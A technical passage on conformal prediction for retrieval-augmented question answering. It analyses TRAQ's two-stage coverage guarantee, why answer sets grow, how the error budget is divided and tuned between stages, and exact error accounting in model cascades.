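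- With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the retrieval threshold has a true coverage of at least 1 − α_ret.
- With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the answer threshold has a true coverage of at least 1 − α_ans.

A first union bound, over the draw of the calibration set, shows that both statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, the argument with failures A and B applies to future questions as before, so the aggregated set covers at least a fraction 1 − α of them.

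For 90% coverage with 90% confidence, each stage in the running example has an error budget of 0.05 and a δ of 0.05. The binomial rule from the first section then allows 8 misses among the 300 calibration questions, because a binomial variable with 300 trials and success probability 0.05 is at most 8 with probability 3.4% and at most 9 with probability 6.5%. Both thresholds move from the 286th to the 292nd smallest score. On average, each stage then covers 292/301, or 97.0%, and the pipeline covers at least 94.0%. The looser thresholds let through more passages and more answers per passage.

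### The experiment

Li and colleagues tested TRAQ on four datasets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, the biomedical dataset BioASQ, and SQuAD-1, which contains questions people wrote about Wikipedia passages. They retrieved passages with Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), using one version trained on the three general datasets and another that they fine-tuned on BioASQ.

The generators were GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 and Llama-2-7B, both from 2023 and now several generations old. The team fine-tuned Llama-2 separately for each of the three general datasets and reported its set sizes only for those three.

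Each dataset supplied 1,000 questions in the 300/300/400 split described earlier, and the team used the tuning questions to choose the error budgets. Every question had the gold passage among the retriever's top 20 and at least one correct response among the 30 generated from that passage. The results therefore show how TRAQ performs when its theorem's assumptions hold, not how it performs on arbitrary questions. The team tested target levels of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, set the confidence for the PAC version to 90%, and ran each experiment with five random seeds.

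Measured separately, the retrieval sets and the answer sets each had coverage close to their target. The averages moved closer when the team increased the number of seeds from five to 20. With the PAC thresholds, coverage was almost always above the target. The theory predicts this pattern, since coverage should fall on either side of the target from run to run with ordinary thresholds and should rarely fall below it with PAC thresholds.

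**The route through the gold passage.** The team estimated how often both stages succeeded by multiplying their two coverage rates, and the result met the target on average. Multiplying gives the true joint rate only if the failures are independent, so this is a weaker check than counting the questions for which both stages succeeded. The theorem itself does not rely on independence.

The team checked directly whether the final aggregated set contained a correct answer. Coverage usually exceeded the target, even with the ordinary thresholds. The generator can sometimes answer from its training, and passages other than the gold one may also contain the answer. With about 15 kept passages and 30 responses for each, the generator has around 450 chances to produce a correct answer, and only 30 of them use the gold passage.

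The first version of the experiment in *TRAC* used Natural Questions with gpt-3.5-turbo and 40 responses per passage, with 516 questions for calibration and 812 for testing. With a 90% target and equal budgets, the aggregated set contained a correct answer for 91% of the test questions, averaged over ten seeds. The other three variants, which tuned the budgets or used the harmonic mean, reached 90% to 92%. In this experiment, at least, the extra routes to a correct answer raised coverage only a little above the guarantee.

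Coverage also held in two variations of the main experiment, one that clustered SQuAD-1 answers with the implication test instead of Rouge and one that added two worked examples to the Natural Questions prompt. Recalibration adjusts the threshold to account for such changes in which answers the generator produces or how the program groups them.

### How the experiment judged correctness

All these coverage rates depend on the rule for deciding whether a response is correct. Li and colleagues counted a response as correct if its Rouge-1 score against the annotated answer was above 0.3, a far more lenient cutoff than the 0.7 they used for clustering. A low cutoff makes sense for accepting longer answers, since "It was the actor James Mason" scores only 0.5 against "James Mason".

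But "James Stewart" also scores 0.5 against "James Mason", because it shares one of two words, and would count as correct. Conversely, the correct answer "James Mason played opposite Judy Garland in the 1954 version of the film" scores 0.27 and would count as wrong. The prompt asked for short answers, which should make this second kind of error less common.

Calibration can compensate for poor clustering by loosening the threshold, which preserves coverage but makes the sets larger. It cannot correct a rule that accepts wrong answers. The theorem still holds in that case, but it guarantees coverage only of answers that pass the rule, whether or not they are true. The aggregated set is especially prone to this error because each additional answer is another chance for an accidental word match. Some of the coverage above the target may come from such matches. This did not happen for the Judy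 Garland question, where none of the six wrong names shares a word with "James Mason".

### Tests with newer models

The theorem applies to any generator, so it still holds for models newer than GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, but the size of the sets and the amount of excess coverage depend on the model. Researchers have since applied conformal methods to newer models in RAG pipelines, but no one appears to have published a repeat of the TRAQ experiment, which builds a separate answer set for each passage and then takes their union.

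Zhou and colleagues ran the closest test, using Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-4o-mini on five datasets, including Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Their pipeline also filters passages with a calibrated threshold and scores answers by their share of repeated samples. Coverage was at or above the target in nearly all cases, and they suggest that ties between the scores may explain the excess. However, the generator writes its answers from the filtered passages together, and the pipeline can retrieve up to three times. The guarantee also differs, because "Can't Answer" counts as a success when none of the sampled answers is correct.

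Other recent work shares less with TRAQ. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CAS*, calibrated the number of retrieved documents for search agents built on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-8B, but they measured the accuracy of single answers, not the coverage of answer sets. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests claim filtering with Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark of RAG uncertainty, builds conformal answer sets without a separate guarantee for retrieval. These experiments show that researchers can calibrate parts of a pipeline with newer models, but not how large TRAQ's final sets would be with those models.

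## Why answer sets grow when stages are combined

TRAQ's guarantee does not limit how many wrong answers the final set contains. Li and colleagues found that the sets grew quickly as the coverage target rose. The table gives average set sizes for the version with tuned error budgets, counted in clusters of answers with the same meaning. Tuning usually produced slightly smaller sets than dividing the budget equally.

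| Generator and dataset | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 90%, PAC version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, BioASQ | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 16.3 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 16.7 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-3.5, SQuAD-1 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 12.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama-2, Natural Questions | 4.8 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 10.6 | 14.2 | 21.5 |
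| Llama-2, TriviaQA | 4.3 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 15.1 | 117.9 | 145.2 |
| Llama-2, SQuAD-1 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 7.6 | 9.5 | 15.1 | 21.9 |

Nearly all of this growth consists of wrong answers. When each question has one correct answer, the average size of a set C splits into two parts, as *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) shows:

E|C| = P(correct answer ∈ C) + Σ P(wrong answer ∈ C), summed over all wrong answers.

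The average number of correct answers per set equals the coverage, which cannot exceed 1. Sets that average 10.3 answers therefore contain at least 9.3 wrong ones on average. On Natural Questions with GPT-3.5, raising the coverage target from 50% to 90% added about 0.4 correct answers and about 6.9 wrong ones per question.

Combining two stages enlarges the answer sets in three ways. Each stage gets only part of the error budget, so both thresholds become looser. The union includes wrong answers from every irrelevant passage the pipeline keeps. The proof does not count correct answers that come from other passages or from the generator's training, so the thresholds are looser than they need to be.

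### How large a set can become

The final set cannot contain more answers than the separate answer sets do in total:

|C_agg(q)| ≤ Σ |C_ans(q, p)|, summed over all p in C_ret(q).

In the *A Star Is Born* example, the four answer sets contained two, two, two and three names. That makes nine, but Judy Garland and James Mason each appeared twice, so the final set had seven.

The answer threshold also limits the size of each answer set. If an answer must account for at least m of the 30 responses to be included, the set can contain at most 30/m answers.

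| Responses an answer needs | Most answers from one passage | Most answers from 20 passages |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 20 |
| 8 | 3 | 60 |
| 3 | 10 | 200 |
| 2 | 15 | 300 |
| 1 | 30 | 600 |

With a threshold of one response in 30, the pipeline keeps every distinct answer that the generator writes. The set reaches 600 answers only if the pipeline also keeps all 20 passages and no two responses mean the same thing. Real sets are smaller, but they can still jump in size because confidence moves in steps of 1/30. Lowering the threshold from two responses to one adds every answer that appeared once, and no threshold in between would add only some of them.

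### Smaller error budgets

A single stage with a 90% target and 300 calibration questions can miss 29 of them. If two stages split the error budget equally, each can miss only 14, so each threshold must cover 15 more of the hardest questions.

How much the answer sets grow depends on how the correct answers to those questions score. Suppose the 271st smallest answer score corresponds to 8 responses in 30, and the 286th to 3, as in the running example. The smaller budget then raises the limit from 3 answers per passage to 10. The retrieval threshold also loosens, and the two effects multiply. If the pipeline goes from 10 passages with two answers each to 15 passages with three answers each, the upper bound on the answer set's size rises from 20 to 45.

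A smaller budget does not always enlarge the sets. Kotte tested a three-stage pipeline that finds names in news text, links them to a database and classifies them. Cutting each stage's budget from 0.10 to 0.033 raised the rate at which all stages succeeded from 86.5% to 93.4%, while the average set stayed at 1.083 outputs. Presumably almost no wrong outputs scored between the old and new thresholds. Kotte also points out that dividing the budget equally gives an easy stage more coverage than it needs.

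On TriviaQA with Llama-2, by contrast, the average set grew from 15.1 answers at 80% coverage to 117.9 at 90%. Li and colleagues suggest that the correct answers' scores varied widely on this dataset, which lowered the share of responses an answer needed to be kept. Under the calibration rule, a few questions can have this effect. With equal budgets and a 90% target, the threshold falls to one response if the correct answer appeared only once for 15 of the 300 calibration questions, compared with 30 at an 80% target. The pipeline then keeps every rare answer to every question, including the easy ones.

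The variation between runs fits this explanation. The PAC version with equal budgets averaged 71.3 answers at 80% coverage, with a spread of 60.7 across the five random seeds. At 90% coverage, it averaged 157.2 answers, with a spread of only 7.7. The threshold may have fallen to one response in some of the 80% runs and all of the 90% runs.

### Wrong answers from irrelevant passages

TRAQ typically keeps about 15 passages, one of which is the gold passage. The others are a problem because the generator often answers from them instead of declining. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer them. When it did not, models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

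Even a reply that declines to answer can add an entry to the set. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 sometimes replied that the passage did not specify where the Great Lakes meet the ocean. TRAQ clusters such replies like any others, so a common one can pass the threshold.

Matching wrong answers take up only one entry in the answer set, so the set grows with the number of different wrong answers. Fifteen passages about one wrong film might add two or three names, but passages about several wrong films add names from each film's cast.

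*URAG* gives indirect evidence of how much reading passages separately can enlarge answer sets. The benchmark uses multiple-choice questions, with Llama-3.1-8B as the main generator. One method it tests, REPLUG, runs the generator on each passage separately and averages the resulting probabilities. REPLUG's sets contained 3.36 options on average, compared with about 2.42 for simple methods that put the passages in one prompt. On ODEX, a set of Python questions, REPLUG and the simplest method were both 86% accurate, but their sets averaged 3.50 and 1.69 options. Some of that gap reflects REPLUG's higher coverage, 97% against 92%. On one health dataset, REPLUG's sets were smaller. Taking the union of the answer sets from each passage should be more sensitive to disagreement than averaging, because one passage is enough to add an answer.

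### Correct answers that the proof does not count

The union bound counts a question as a failure whenever the retrieval set misses its gold passage. But Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the retrieved text was insufficient. Suppose the retrieval set misses the gold passage for 5% of questions, the generator fails on another 5%, and the final set still contains a correct answer for half of the retrieval failures. Coverage is then 92.5%, although the developer asked for 90%.

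Stricter thresholds would have been enough in this case, but calibrating the two stages separately cannot show this. Calibrating on the final answer set could show it, as a later section explains.

The number of extra answers depends on how steeply the sets grow as the coverage target rises. On Natural Questions with GPT-3.5, raising the target from 80% to 90% adds 4.2 answers, so 2.5 unneeded points would add roughly one. On TriviaQA with Llama-2, the same increase adds more than 100 answers, so 2.5 points would add about 25. The excess may also be smaller than in this example, as it was in the first version of the experiment.

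### The price of the PAC guarantee

The PAC version makes the sets even larger. At a 90% target, its sets were 22% to 83% larger than the ordinary ones, depending on the dataset and generator. At a 50% target, the difference was 14% to 35%.

The PAC rule lets each stage miss fewer calibration questions. With equal budgets and a 90% target, the limit falls from 14 to 8, so the threshold moves further into the part of the score distribution where wrong answers are common. It also takes only 9 difficult questions, instead of 15, to lower the answer threshold to one response.

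More calibration data brings average coverage under the PAC rule closer to its target. With 3,000 questions instead of 300, each stage's average coverage would fall from 97.0% to under 96%. The ordinary version would change much less because its average coverage is already close to its target.

### Computing cost

A standard RAG pipeline generates one answer per question. TRAQ generates 30 for each passage it keeps, or 450 for 15 passages and 600 for a full pool of 20. Li and colleagues name this computational overhead as a key problem for future research. Processing the passages in parallel can reduce the waiting time, but not the total computation.

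The program must also group the responses. If it compares every pair, the 30 responses for one passage require 435 comparisons, and 15 passages require 6,525 before the final removal of duplicates. These comparisons take little compute with a word-overlap score but a lot when a language model judges each pair.

Calibration requires fewer generated responses per question than tuning the error budgets because it uses only the gold passage. For 300 questions, the generator produces 9,000 responses for calibration. Tuning also requires answers from the other passages, up to 180,000 responses for 300 questions with 20 passages each. The developer can generate these once and reuse them for every division of the budget.

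Sampling fewer responses would reduce computation and the maximum set size, but it would also miss more correct answers. If the generator gives the correct answer 5% of the time, that answer has a 79% chance of appearing at least once in 30 responses, but only a 40% chance in 10.

### Ways to shrink the sets

Removing duplicates preserves the guarantee when the clustering is sound, but it removes only repeated answers, and the clustering misses some of them. When asked who plays Zack and Cody in *The Suite Life*, the equal-budget version returned "Dylan and Cole Sprouse", "Cole Sprouse" and "Dylan Sprouse". The full answer has a Rouge-1 score of 0.67 with each brother's name, just below the 0.7 cutoff for merging. A lower cutoff would merge the three, but the program might then display only one brother. The developer would also have to recalibrate, because larger clusters change the confidence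 scores.

**A finer confidence score** can separate answers that appear equally often. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, calculate that estimating an answer's probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, would take 9,604 samples. They instead combine an answer's share of the responses with how scattered the responses to the question are and how similar the answer is to the most frequent one. On TriviaQA without retrieval, using Llama-2-13B and an 80% coverage target, this gave 2.19 answers per question, compared with 2.70 for the same coverage when keeping a fixed number of the most frequent answers. The guarantee still holds if the developer chooses the weights on separate questions and recomputes the threshold. Such a score could prevent the jump at one response in 30, but the union would still add wrong answers from irrelevant passages.

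A better retriever, or a reranker that rescores the candidate pool with a slower and more accurate model, reduces the number of passages in the retrieval set. The developer must recompute the retrieval threshold for the new scores, but the answer threshold can stay the same because it was calibrated only on gold passages. Suppose the generator writes 30 responses per passage and each answer needs 3 of them to be included. Shrinking the retrieval set from 15 passages to 5 then cuts the total from 450 responses to 150 and the size limit from 150 answers to 50. The final sets may shrink by less than two thirds, because the remaining passages are those most similar to the question, such as articles about other versions of the same film, and these can produce confident wrong answers.

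Giving the generator all the passages at once removes the union. The pipeline then produces one answer set, with at most 30 answers from 30 responses, and the generator can compare the passages before it answers. But the per-passage proof no longer applies, as the previous section explained, so the developer needs a new calibration and a new proof.

Irrelevant passages in a combined prompt can worsen answers and enlarge conformal sets. According to *The Distracting Effect* (2025), highly distracting passages can do harm even when the prompt also contains a relevant one. *NeoQA* (2025) added up to 80 irrelevant news articles to prompts and found that most of the decline in performance came within the first 20, with the smallest models declining most. When *URAG* added ten irrelevant documents to the ten retrieved ones, the simplest method's average set grew from 2.05 to 2.36 options on the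 fact-checking dataset DialFact and from 2.46 to 4.47 on a dataset that matches descriptions to code changes. It did not grow on ODEX, where the model already knew most of the answers.

Combined prompts do not ensure small sets. Zhou and colleagues' pipeline uses them and samples 15 answers in each of up to three rounds. Averaged over targets from 75% to 95%, its sets for Natural Questions had 5.8 answers with GPT-4o-mini, 9.4 with Gemma-2-9B and 19.6 with Qwen3.5-9B. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, the sets with Qwen3.5-9B averaged 43.3 answers, close to the 45 that three rounds can produce. The team sampled at a high temperature, which makes responses more varied and probably contributed to these sizes.

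## Dividing the error budget between stages

TRAQ's guarantee depends only on the sum of the two error budgets. A developer who wants 90% coverage can allow an error of 0.05 at each stage, or 0.02 for retrieval and 0.08 for answers, or any other pair that adds up to 0.10. But the choice of pair can greatly change the size of the final sets.

### Three ways to divide 0.10

With 300 calibration questions, a budget of 0.02 sets a stage's threshold at the 295th smallest score and allows 5 misses. A budget of 0.08 sets it at the 277th and allows 23. Together the two stages allow 28 misses, the same total as an even division, which allows 14 per stage.

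The table applies three divisions to the question about *A Star Is Born*, using the invented scores from the earlier example. Suppose also that the 277th and 295th passage scores correspond to inner products of 74 and 65, and that the 277th and 295th answer scores correspond to 6 and 2 responses in 30. With a cutoff of 65, the passage on the 1937 film enters the retrieval set. Suppose that, given this passage, the generator names Fredric March in 17 responses and Janet Gaynor in 13.

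| Retrieval budget | Answer budget | Inner product needed | Passages kept | Responses needed | Names in the final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 65 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 70 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 74 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A large retrieval budget works best here because the wrong names come from passages on the wrong films, and the generator repeats them often. Raising the answer threshold from 3 responses to 6 removes only Danny Kaye. Raising the retrieval threshold from 70 to 74 removes the passages on the 2018 film and on Garland's life, which eliminates four names. The looser answer threshold then admits Barbra Streisand, who appeared in 2 responses.

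A large answer budget is better when the generator spreads its responses over many rare answers. With an answer budget of 0.08, the threshold falls to a single response only if the correct answer appeared just once for 24 calibration questions, instead of 15 with an even split. The larger answer budget also makes the retrieval set longer, but this does little harm if the extra passages mostly repeat the same answers.

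A division is generally worth changing if moving one permitted miss from one stage to the other makes the sets smaller on average. To find out, the developer has to test the change on complete questions, with all their passages and answers. The calibration scores of correct outputs are not enough, because set size depends on how many wrong outputs lie near each threshold.

### How TRAQ tunes the budgets

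Li and colleagues search for a good division with Bayesian optimisation, a method for problems in which each trial is expensive. The search uses the 300 questions they set aside for tuning:

1. Try a few divisions spread over the possible range, and measure the average set size for each.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical model that predicts the average set size for divisions not yet tried and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
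3. Use the model to choose the next pair of budgets, typically one with a low predicted size or a very uncertain one, and rescale the pair so that it adds up to α.
4. Compute both thresholds from the tuning questions at these budgets.
5. Build the aggregated set for every tuning question and average the number of answers.
6. Update the model with this result, and return to step 3 until a fixed number of trials is complete.
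7. Keep the budgets that gave the smallest average, and discard the thresholds.
8. Compute new thresholds at those budgets from the 300 calibration questions.

The search can minimise other quantities too. In one experiment, Li and colleagues minimised the number of differently worded answers instead of the number of meanings. A developer who wants to reduce computation could minimise the number of passages the generator reads.

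Bayesian optimisation is unnecessary for two stages. Thresholds move only in whole ranks, so with 300 questions and α = 0.10 there are 29 ways to divide the 28 misses between the stages. Once the generator has written its responses for the tuning questions, a program can try all 29. The number grows quickly with more stages, to 406 for three and 23,751 for five, so a guided search makes more sense there. Zhou and colleagues use a grid search to divide an answer budget among up to three rounds of retrieval, with the retrieval budget fixed at 0.10.

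### Why the search needs its own questions

The theorem holds for any division of the error budget that is fixed before the developer looks at the calibration scores. A developer who wants to tune the division therefore needs a separate tuning set. Choosing budgets by the calibration scores tends to make the thresholds too strict, just as choosing a retriever by them does.

Suppose two divisions give sets of the same average size in the long run. The true coverage of each still varies by chance, by about 1.7 percentage points, and lower coverage goes with smaller sets. A developer who picks the division with smaller sets will tend to pick the one that covers less. If the two chance errors were independent, the chosen division's coverage would average about one percentage point below the target. Real divisions share calibration questions, which makes their errors more alike and the loss smaller,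 but a search compares many more than two divisions, which makes the loss larger.

In *Aggregating Conformal Prediction Sets via α-Allocation*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025) divide α among several prediction sets for the same quantity and keep only the values that all the sets contain. If they choose the division using the calibration data, the exact guarantee is lost, because the new example plays no part in that choice and so is no longer exchangeable with the calibration examples. They prove that any shortfall in coverage shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. In two of their three simulated settings, the method that reused the calibration data fell slightly below its 90% target, and the gap narrowed as the calibration set grew from 100 examples to 600. Using separate tuning data to choose the division restores the exact guarantee. RAG pipelines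 combine sets differently, but the same argument about exchangeability applies.

The problem also arises outside budget allocation. Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* that choosing the smallest of several valid sets can invalidate the coverage guarantee. They propose a correction based on the stability of the selection.

Splitting the questions between tuning and calibration leaves fewer for each, as *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) notes. For TRAQ, the effect is modest. At a budget of 0.05, adding the 300 tuning questions to the calibration set would leave average coverage almost unchanged and reduce the variation in a stage's true coverage from about 1.3 percentage points to 0.9. But a team with only 100 labelled questions may do better to divide the budget evenly and calibrate on all of them.

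### What tuning saved

Li and colleagues found that, at the 80% and 90% targets, their tuned budgets made the sets 16.2% smaller on average than an even division did (18.1% for GPT-3.5 and 14.2% for Llama-2). The table gives the average number of answers per question, first with an even division and then with tuned budgets.

| Generator and dataset | 60% | 80% | 90% | 90%, PAC version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
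| GPT-3.5, BioASQ | 2.9 → 2.9 | 5.0 → 4.4 | 10.3 → 8.9 | 21.3 → 16.3 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 3.7 → 3.7 | 6.4 → 6.1 | 12.2 → 10.3 | 23.6 → 16.7 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 2.4 → 2.5 | 3.8 → 3.7 | 5.8 → 5.9 | 7.8 → 7.2 |
| GPT-3.5, SQuAD-1 | 4.1 → 4.1 | 8.2 → 6.2 | 14.1 → 12.6 | 25.9 → 21.3 |
| Llama-2, Natural Questions | 6.1 → 6.1 | 10.7 → 10.6 | 15.6 → 14.2 | 25.0 → 21.5 |
| Llama-2, TriviaQA | 6.8 → 5.8 | 19.1 → 15.1 | 122.6 → 117.9 | 157.2 → 145.2 |
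| Llama-2, SQuAD-1 | 6.5 → 5.7 | 11.4 → 9.5 | 18.0 → 15.1 | 23.7 → 21.9 |

The 16.2% covers both versions of TRAQ, but most of the benefit went to the PAC version. Across the datasets and the two high targets, the average percentage saving was about 11% for the ordinary version and 18% for the PAC version. The PAC average drops to about 15% without TriviaQA with Llama-2 at an 80% target, where tuning cut the sets from 71.3 answers to 29.3.

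At targets of 50% to 70%, tuning the ordinary version saved nothing on average with GPT-3.5 and about 8% with Llama-2. This would be expected if wrong outputs are rare at loose targets and common at stricter ones. At a 60% target, each stage can miss about 60 of the 300 calibration questions, and moving a few misses between stages hardly changes the sets.

Tuning did not help with GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA at a 90% target, where the sets grew from 5.8 answers to 5.9. That difference is well within the variation between runs, but so are several of the improvements. On BioASQ at 90%, for example, tuning reduced set size by 1.4 answers, but sizes across the five random seeds had a spread of 2.0 with tuning and 1.1 with an even split. The evidence for tuning is that it made the sets smaller in most of the comparisons at high targets.

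It also did little to shrink the very large answer sets on TriviaQA with Llama-2 at the 90% target, though a more extreme division might have. At the 80% target, an even division gives the answer stage an error budget of 0.10, and the sets averaged only 19.1 answers. Giving the answer stage nearly all of the 0.10 budget at the 90% target would bring its threshold close to the one used at 80%, but the pipeline would then have to keep almost every passage in the pool.

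Uneven budgets are risky if the calibration data do not match later questions. In the three-stage pipeline for names in news text, Kotte tuned the budgets to 0.09 for the first stage and 0.005 for each of the others. All three stages then succeeded on only 83.4% of the test examples, below both the guaranteed 90% and the 93.4% achieved with an even division. The calibration and test sentences were probably not exchangeable. With a budget of 0.10, the first stage covered 86.0% of the test sentences, but an average of 90.2% when Kotte pooled the calibration and test sentences and split them again at random. This mismatch did the most damage in the first stage, where Kotte had placed almost the entire budget.

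### How loose the union bound is

Multiplying the stages' coverage rates can recover some of the error budget, because it gives a sharper bound than summing their error rates. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Zhenpeng Li, 2026) presents this product alongside the union bound. The product bound holds only if each stage meets its target among the inputs on which all earlier stages succeeded.

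A RAG developer with independently drawn questions could meet this condition by fixing the retrieval threshold first, then setting the answer threshold using other questions whose gold passage passes the retrieval threshold. This raises the guaranteed coverage only slightly. For two stages with budgets of 0.05 each, multiplying the coverage levels gives 0.9025, compared with 0.90 from summing the budgets. For five stages with budgets of 0.02 each, the product is about 0.904, and the sum again gives 0.90.

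If stages share an error budget of 0.10 equally, the product of their coverage levels stays below 0.905, no matter how many stages there are. That is less than half a percentage point above 0.90, which is too small a gain to justify splitting the calibration data.

The difference grows with the total budget, as the support and refutation sets of Jenkins and Cardei show. The table puts both bounds beside the measured rate at which both sets contained gold evidence:

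| Budget per set | Union bound | Product of the two targets | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.900 | 0.9025 | 0.921 |
| 0.10 | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.843 |
| 0.20 | 0.600 | 0.640 | 0.694 |

At each level, the measured joint coverage was within half a point of the product of the two sets' measured coverage rates, so their failures were close to independent. With budgets of 0.05 for each stage, joint coverage was 2.1 points above the union bound. Only a quarter of a point of that gap comes from adding the error budgets instead of multiplying the target coverage rates. With budgets of 0.20, this difference accounts for 4 of the 9.4 points.

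The more often stages fail on the same inputs, the more unused error budget there is to recover. If two stages each fail on 5% of inputs and their failures have a correlation of 0.30, both fail on about 1.7%, and joint coverage is 91.7%. Zhenpeng Li found an average correlation of 0.30 in pipelines that classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack. Over 12 combinations of language model and dataset, joint coverage averaged 92.7% against a 90% target. The failures seemed to overlap because some inputs were hard for both stages, not because the same model performed both.

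A guarantee can use such an overlap only if there is data to prove it exists. In the same experiments, testing both stages together gave a bound 13.7% tighter than the union bound when the sample was large enough, but a worse one when it was smaller. Combining separate guarantees for each stage with an estimate of their overlap gained only 0.6% on average.

How a team defines failure can also create a false overlap. Zhenpeng Li shows that when the first stage picks a broad category and the second must choose a label within it, errors in the first stage force errors in the second, and the measured correlation is close to 1. Something similar would happen in a RAG pipeline if the team measured answer failures in complete runs, where a missing gold passage often causes a wrong answer. Supplying the gold passage, as TRAQ does in calibration, avoids this.

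For a two-stage pipeline with a 90% target, the looseness of the union bound therefore matters little unless both stages tend to fail on the same questions. It can matter much more with more stages. If five stages each had an error budget of 0.02 and always failed on the same questions, coverage would be 98% instead of the targeted 90%. The looseness also matters when the sets grow steeply near the target, as they did on TriviaQA with Llama-2. In such cases, a developer can test combinations of thresholds on the whole pipeline, as *Towards Trustworthy Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does for answers drawn from a database of linked facts.

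### How many calibration questions the stages need

Dividing the budget also raises the minimum size of the calibration set. The lower limit of 1/(n + 1) now applies to each stage's budget, which is α/k for k equal stages:

α/k ≥ 1/(n + 1), which gives n ≥ k/α − 1.

When the error budget is split evenly, 90% coverage requires at least 19 calibration questions for two stages and 49 for five. For 99% coverage, the minimums are 199 and 499. *Batch Predictive Inference* (2024) gives a similar condition for a budget divided over m parts, where the prediction set is trivial unless n exceeds m/α. When the split is uneven, the smallest budget determines the minimum number of questions. A stage with a budget of 0.02 needs 49 questions even if the other stage has 0.08.

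These minimums are too small for practical use, because the threshold is then the single worst calibration score. With 49 questions and a budget of 0.02, a stage's true coverage has a mean of 98% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, as large as the error the budget permits. For each stage to be able to miss m calibration questions, the developer needs

n ≥ k(m + 1)/α − 1.

Two stages that can each miss 14 questions need 299, which is why the running example works with 300. Five such stages need 749.

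The PAC version needs more calibration questions because it must also divide the permitted chance of a misleading calibration set among the stages. Even a threshold with no calibration misses is acceptable only if (1 − α/k)ⁿ ≤ δ/k. For 90% coverage with 90% confidence, this requires at least 22 questions for one stage, 59 for two and 194 for five.

The same questions can serve every stage, but each question then needs a label for every stage. In TRAQ, each question needs both a gold passage and a correct answer.

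### Model cascades, where stage errors add exactly

The union bound is loose because one question can cause a failure at both stages. In a model cascade this cannot happen. A cascade sends each query to a cheap model first and returns its answer if the model's confidence passes a threshold. Otherwise, a more expensive model tries, and so on. At most one model's answer is accepted, so each accepted error belongs to exactly one stage:

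P(the cascade accepts a wrong answer) = Σ P(stage k accepts a wrong answer), summed over all stages.

*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this equation to divide an error budget among three models: Llama-3.2-3B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen3-14B. Each stage's share limits its wrong answers as a percentage of all queries, not just of the queries it accepts. If a model accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets two wrong, it uses 2 percentage points of the budget, although 20% of its accepted answers are wrong.

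The errors in a RAG pipeline would also add exactly if the developer counted an answer failure only when the retrieval set contains the gold passage. But the answer-failure rate would then depend on the retrieval threshold, so the developer could no longer calibrate the two stages separately.

Sun and colleagues chose the budgets and ran the final test on separate queries. For each dataset, they used 255 queries to construct candidate settings under eight rules for dividing the budget. The rules take into account a model's cost, the share of queries that reach it and its error rate. They used another 1,000 queries to choose the candidate with the lowest cost relative to its accuracy. They then fixed the budgets and thresholds, tested the three stages on 318, 318 and 384 new queries, and measured the final performance on another 300.

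A stage with n test queries and m wrong accepted answers passes if (m + 1)/(n + 1) is at most its budget. The cascade goes into use only if every stage passes, and otherwise a fallback chosen in advance replaces it. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the published statistics correspond to these counts for a total budget of 0.45:

| Model | Budget | Wrong accepted answers permitted | Wrong accepted answers found |
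|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.263 | 82 | 81 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.132 | 40 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.055 | 20 | 7 |

A poor division can waste budget even when the stages' error rates add exactly. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the stages' corrected error rates added up to only 0.18, against a total budget of 0.25. The cascade still failed because 11 of the third model's accepted answers were wrong and its share allowed 10.

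At a total budget of 0.45, the cascade passed on MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, a benchmark for common-sense sentence completion. Compared with an even division, giving cheaper models more of the budget increased accuracy per unit of cost by 16.8%, 10.6% and 46.7%, respectively, but lowered accuracy by 2.7, 3.0 and 1.3 percentage points. Testing each stage separately, rather than the whole cascade at once, reduced the share of wrong accepted answers by 1.3 to 2 percentage points, or only four to six of the 300 test queries.

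A budget of 0.45 is also a weak guarantee, since it allows the cascade to accept wrong answers for nearly half of all queries. The smallest budgets that passed were 0.35 on MMLU, 0.30 on GSM8K and 0.40 on HellaSwag. The theorem does not cover a budget that a developer picks after seeing which ones pass, and it does not count errors made by the fallback. On all three datasets, GLM-4-9B alone was cheaper and more accurate than the cascade.

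Sun and colleagues did not test the method on retrieval. Their equation would apply to a pipeline that answers from the model's training when the model is confident and searches the corpus only when it is not, because only one branch would answer each question. In the search branch, a wrong answer could still come from the retriever, the generator or both.

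## Calibrating the whole pipeline at once

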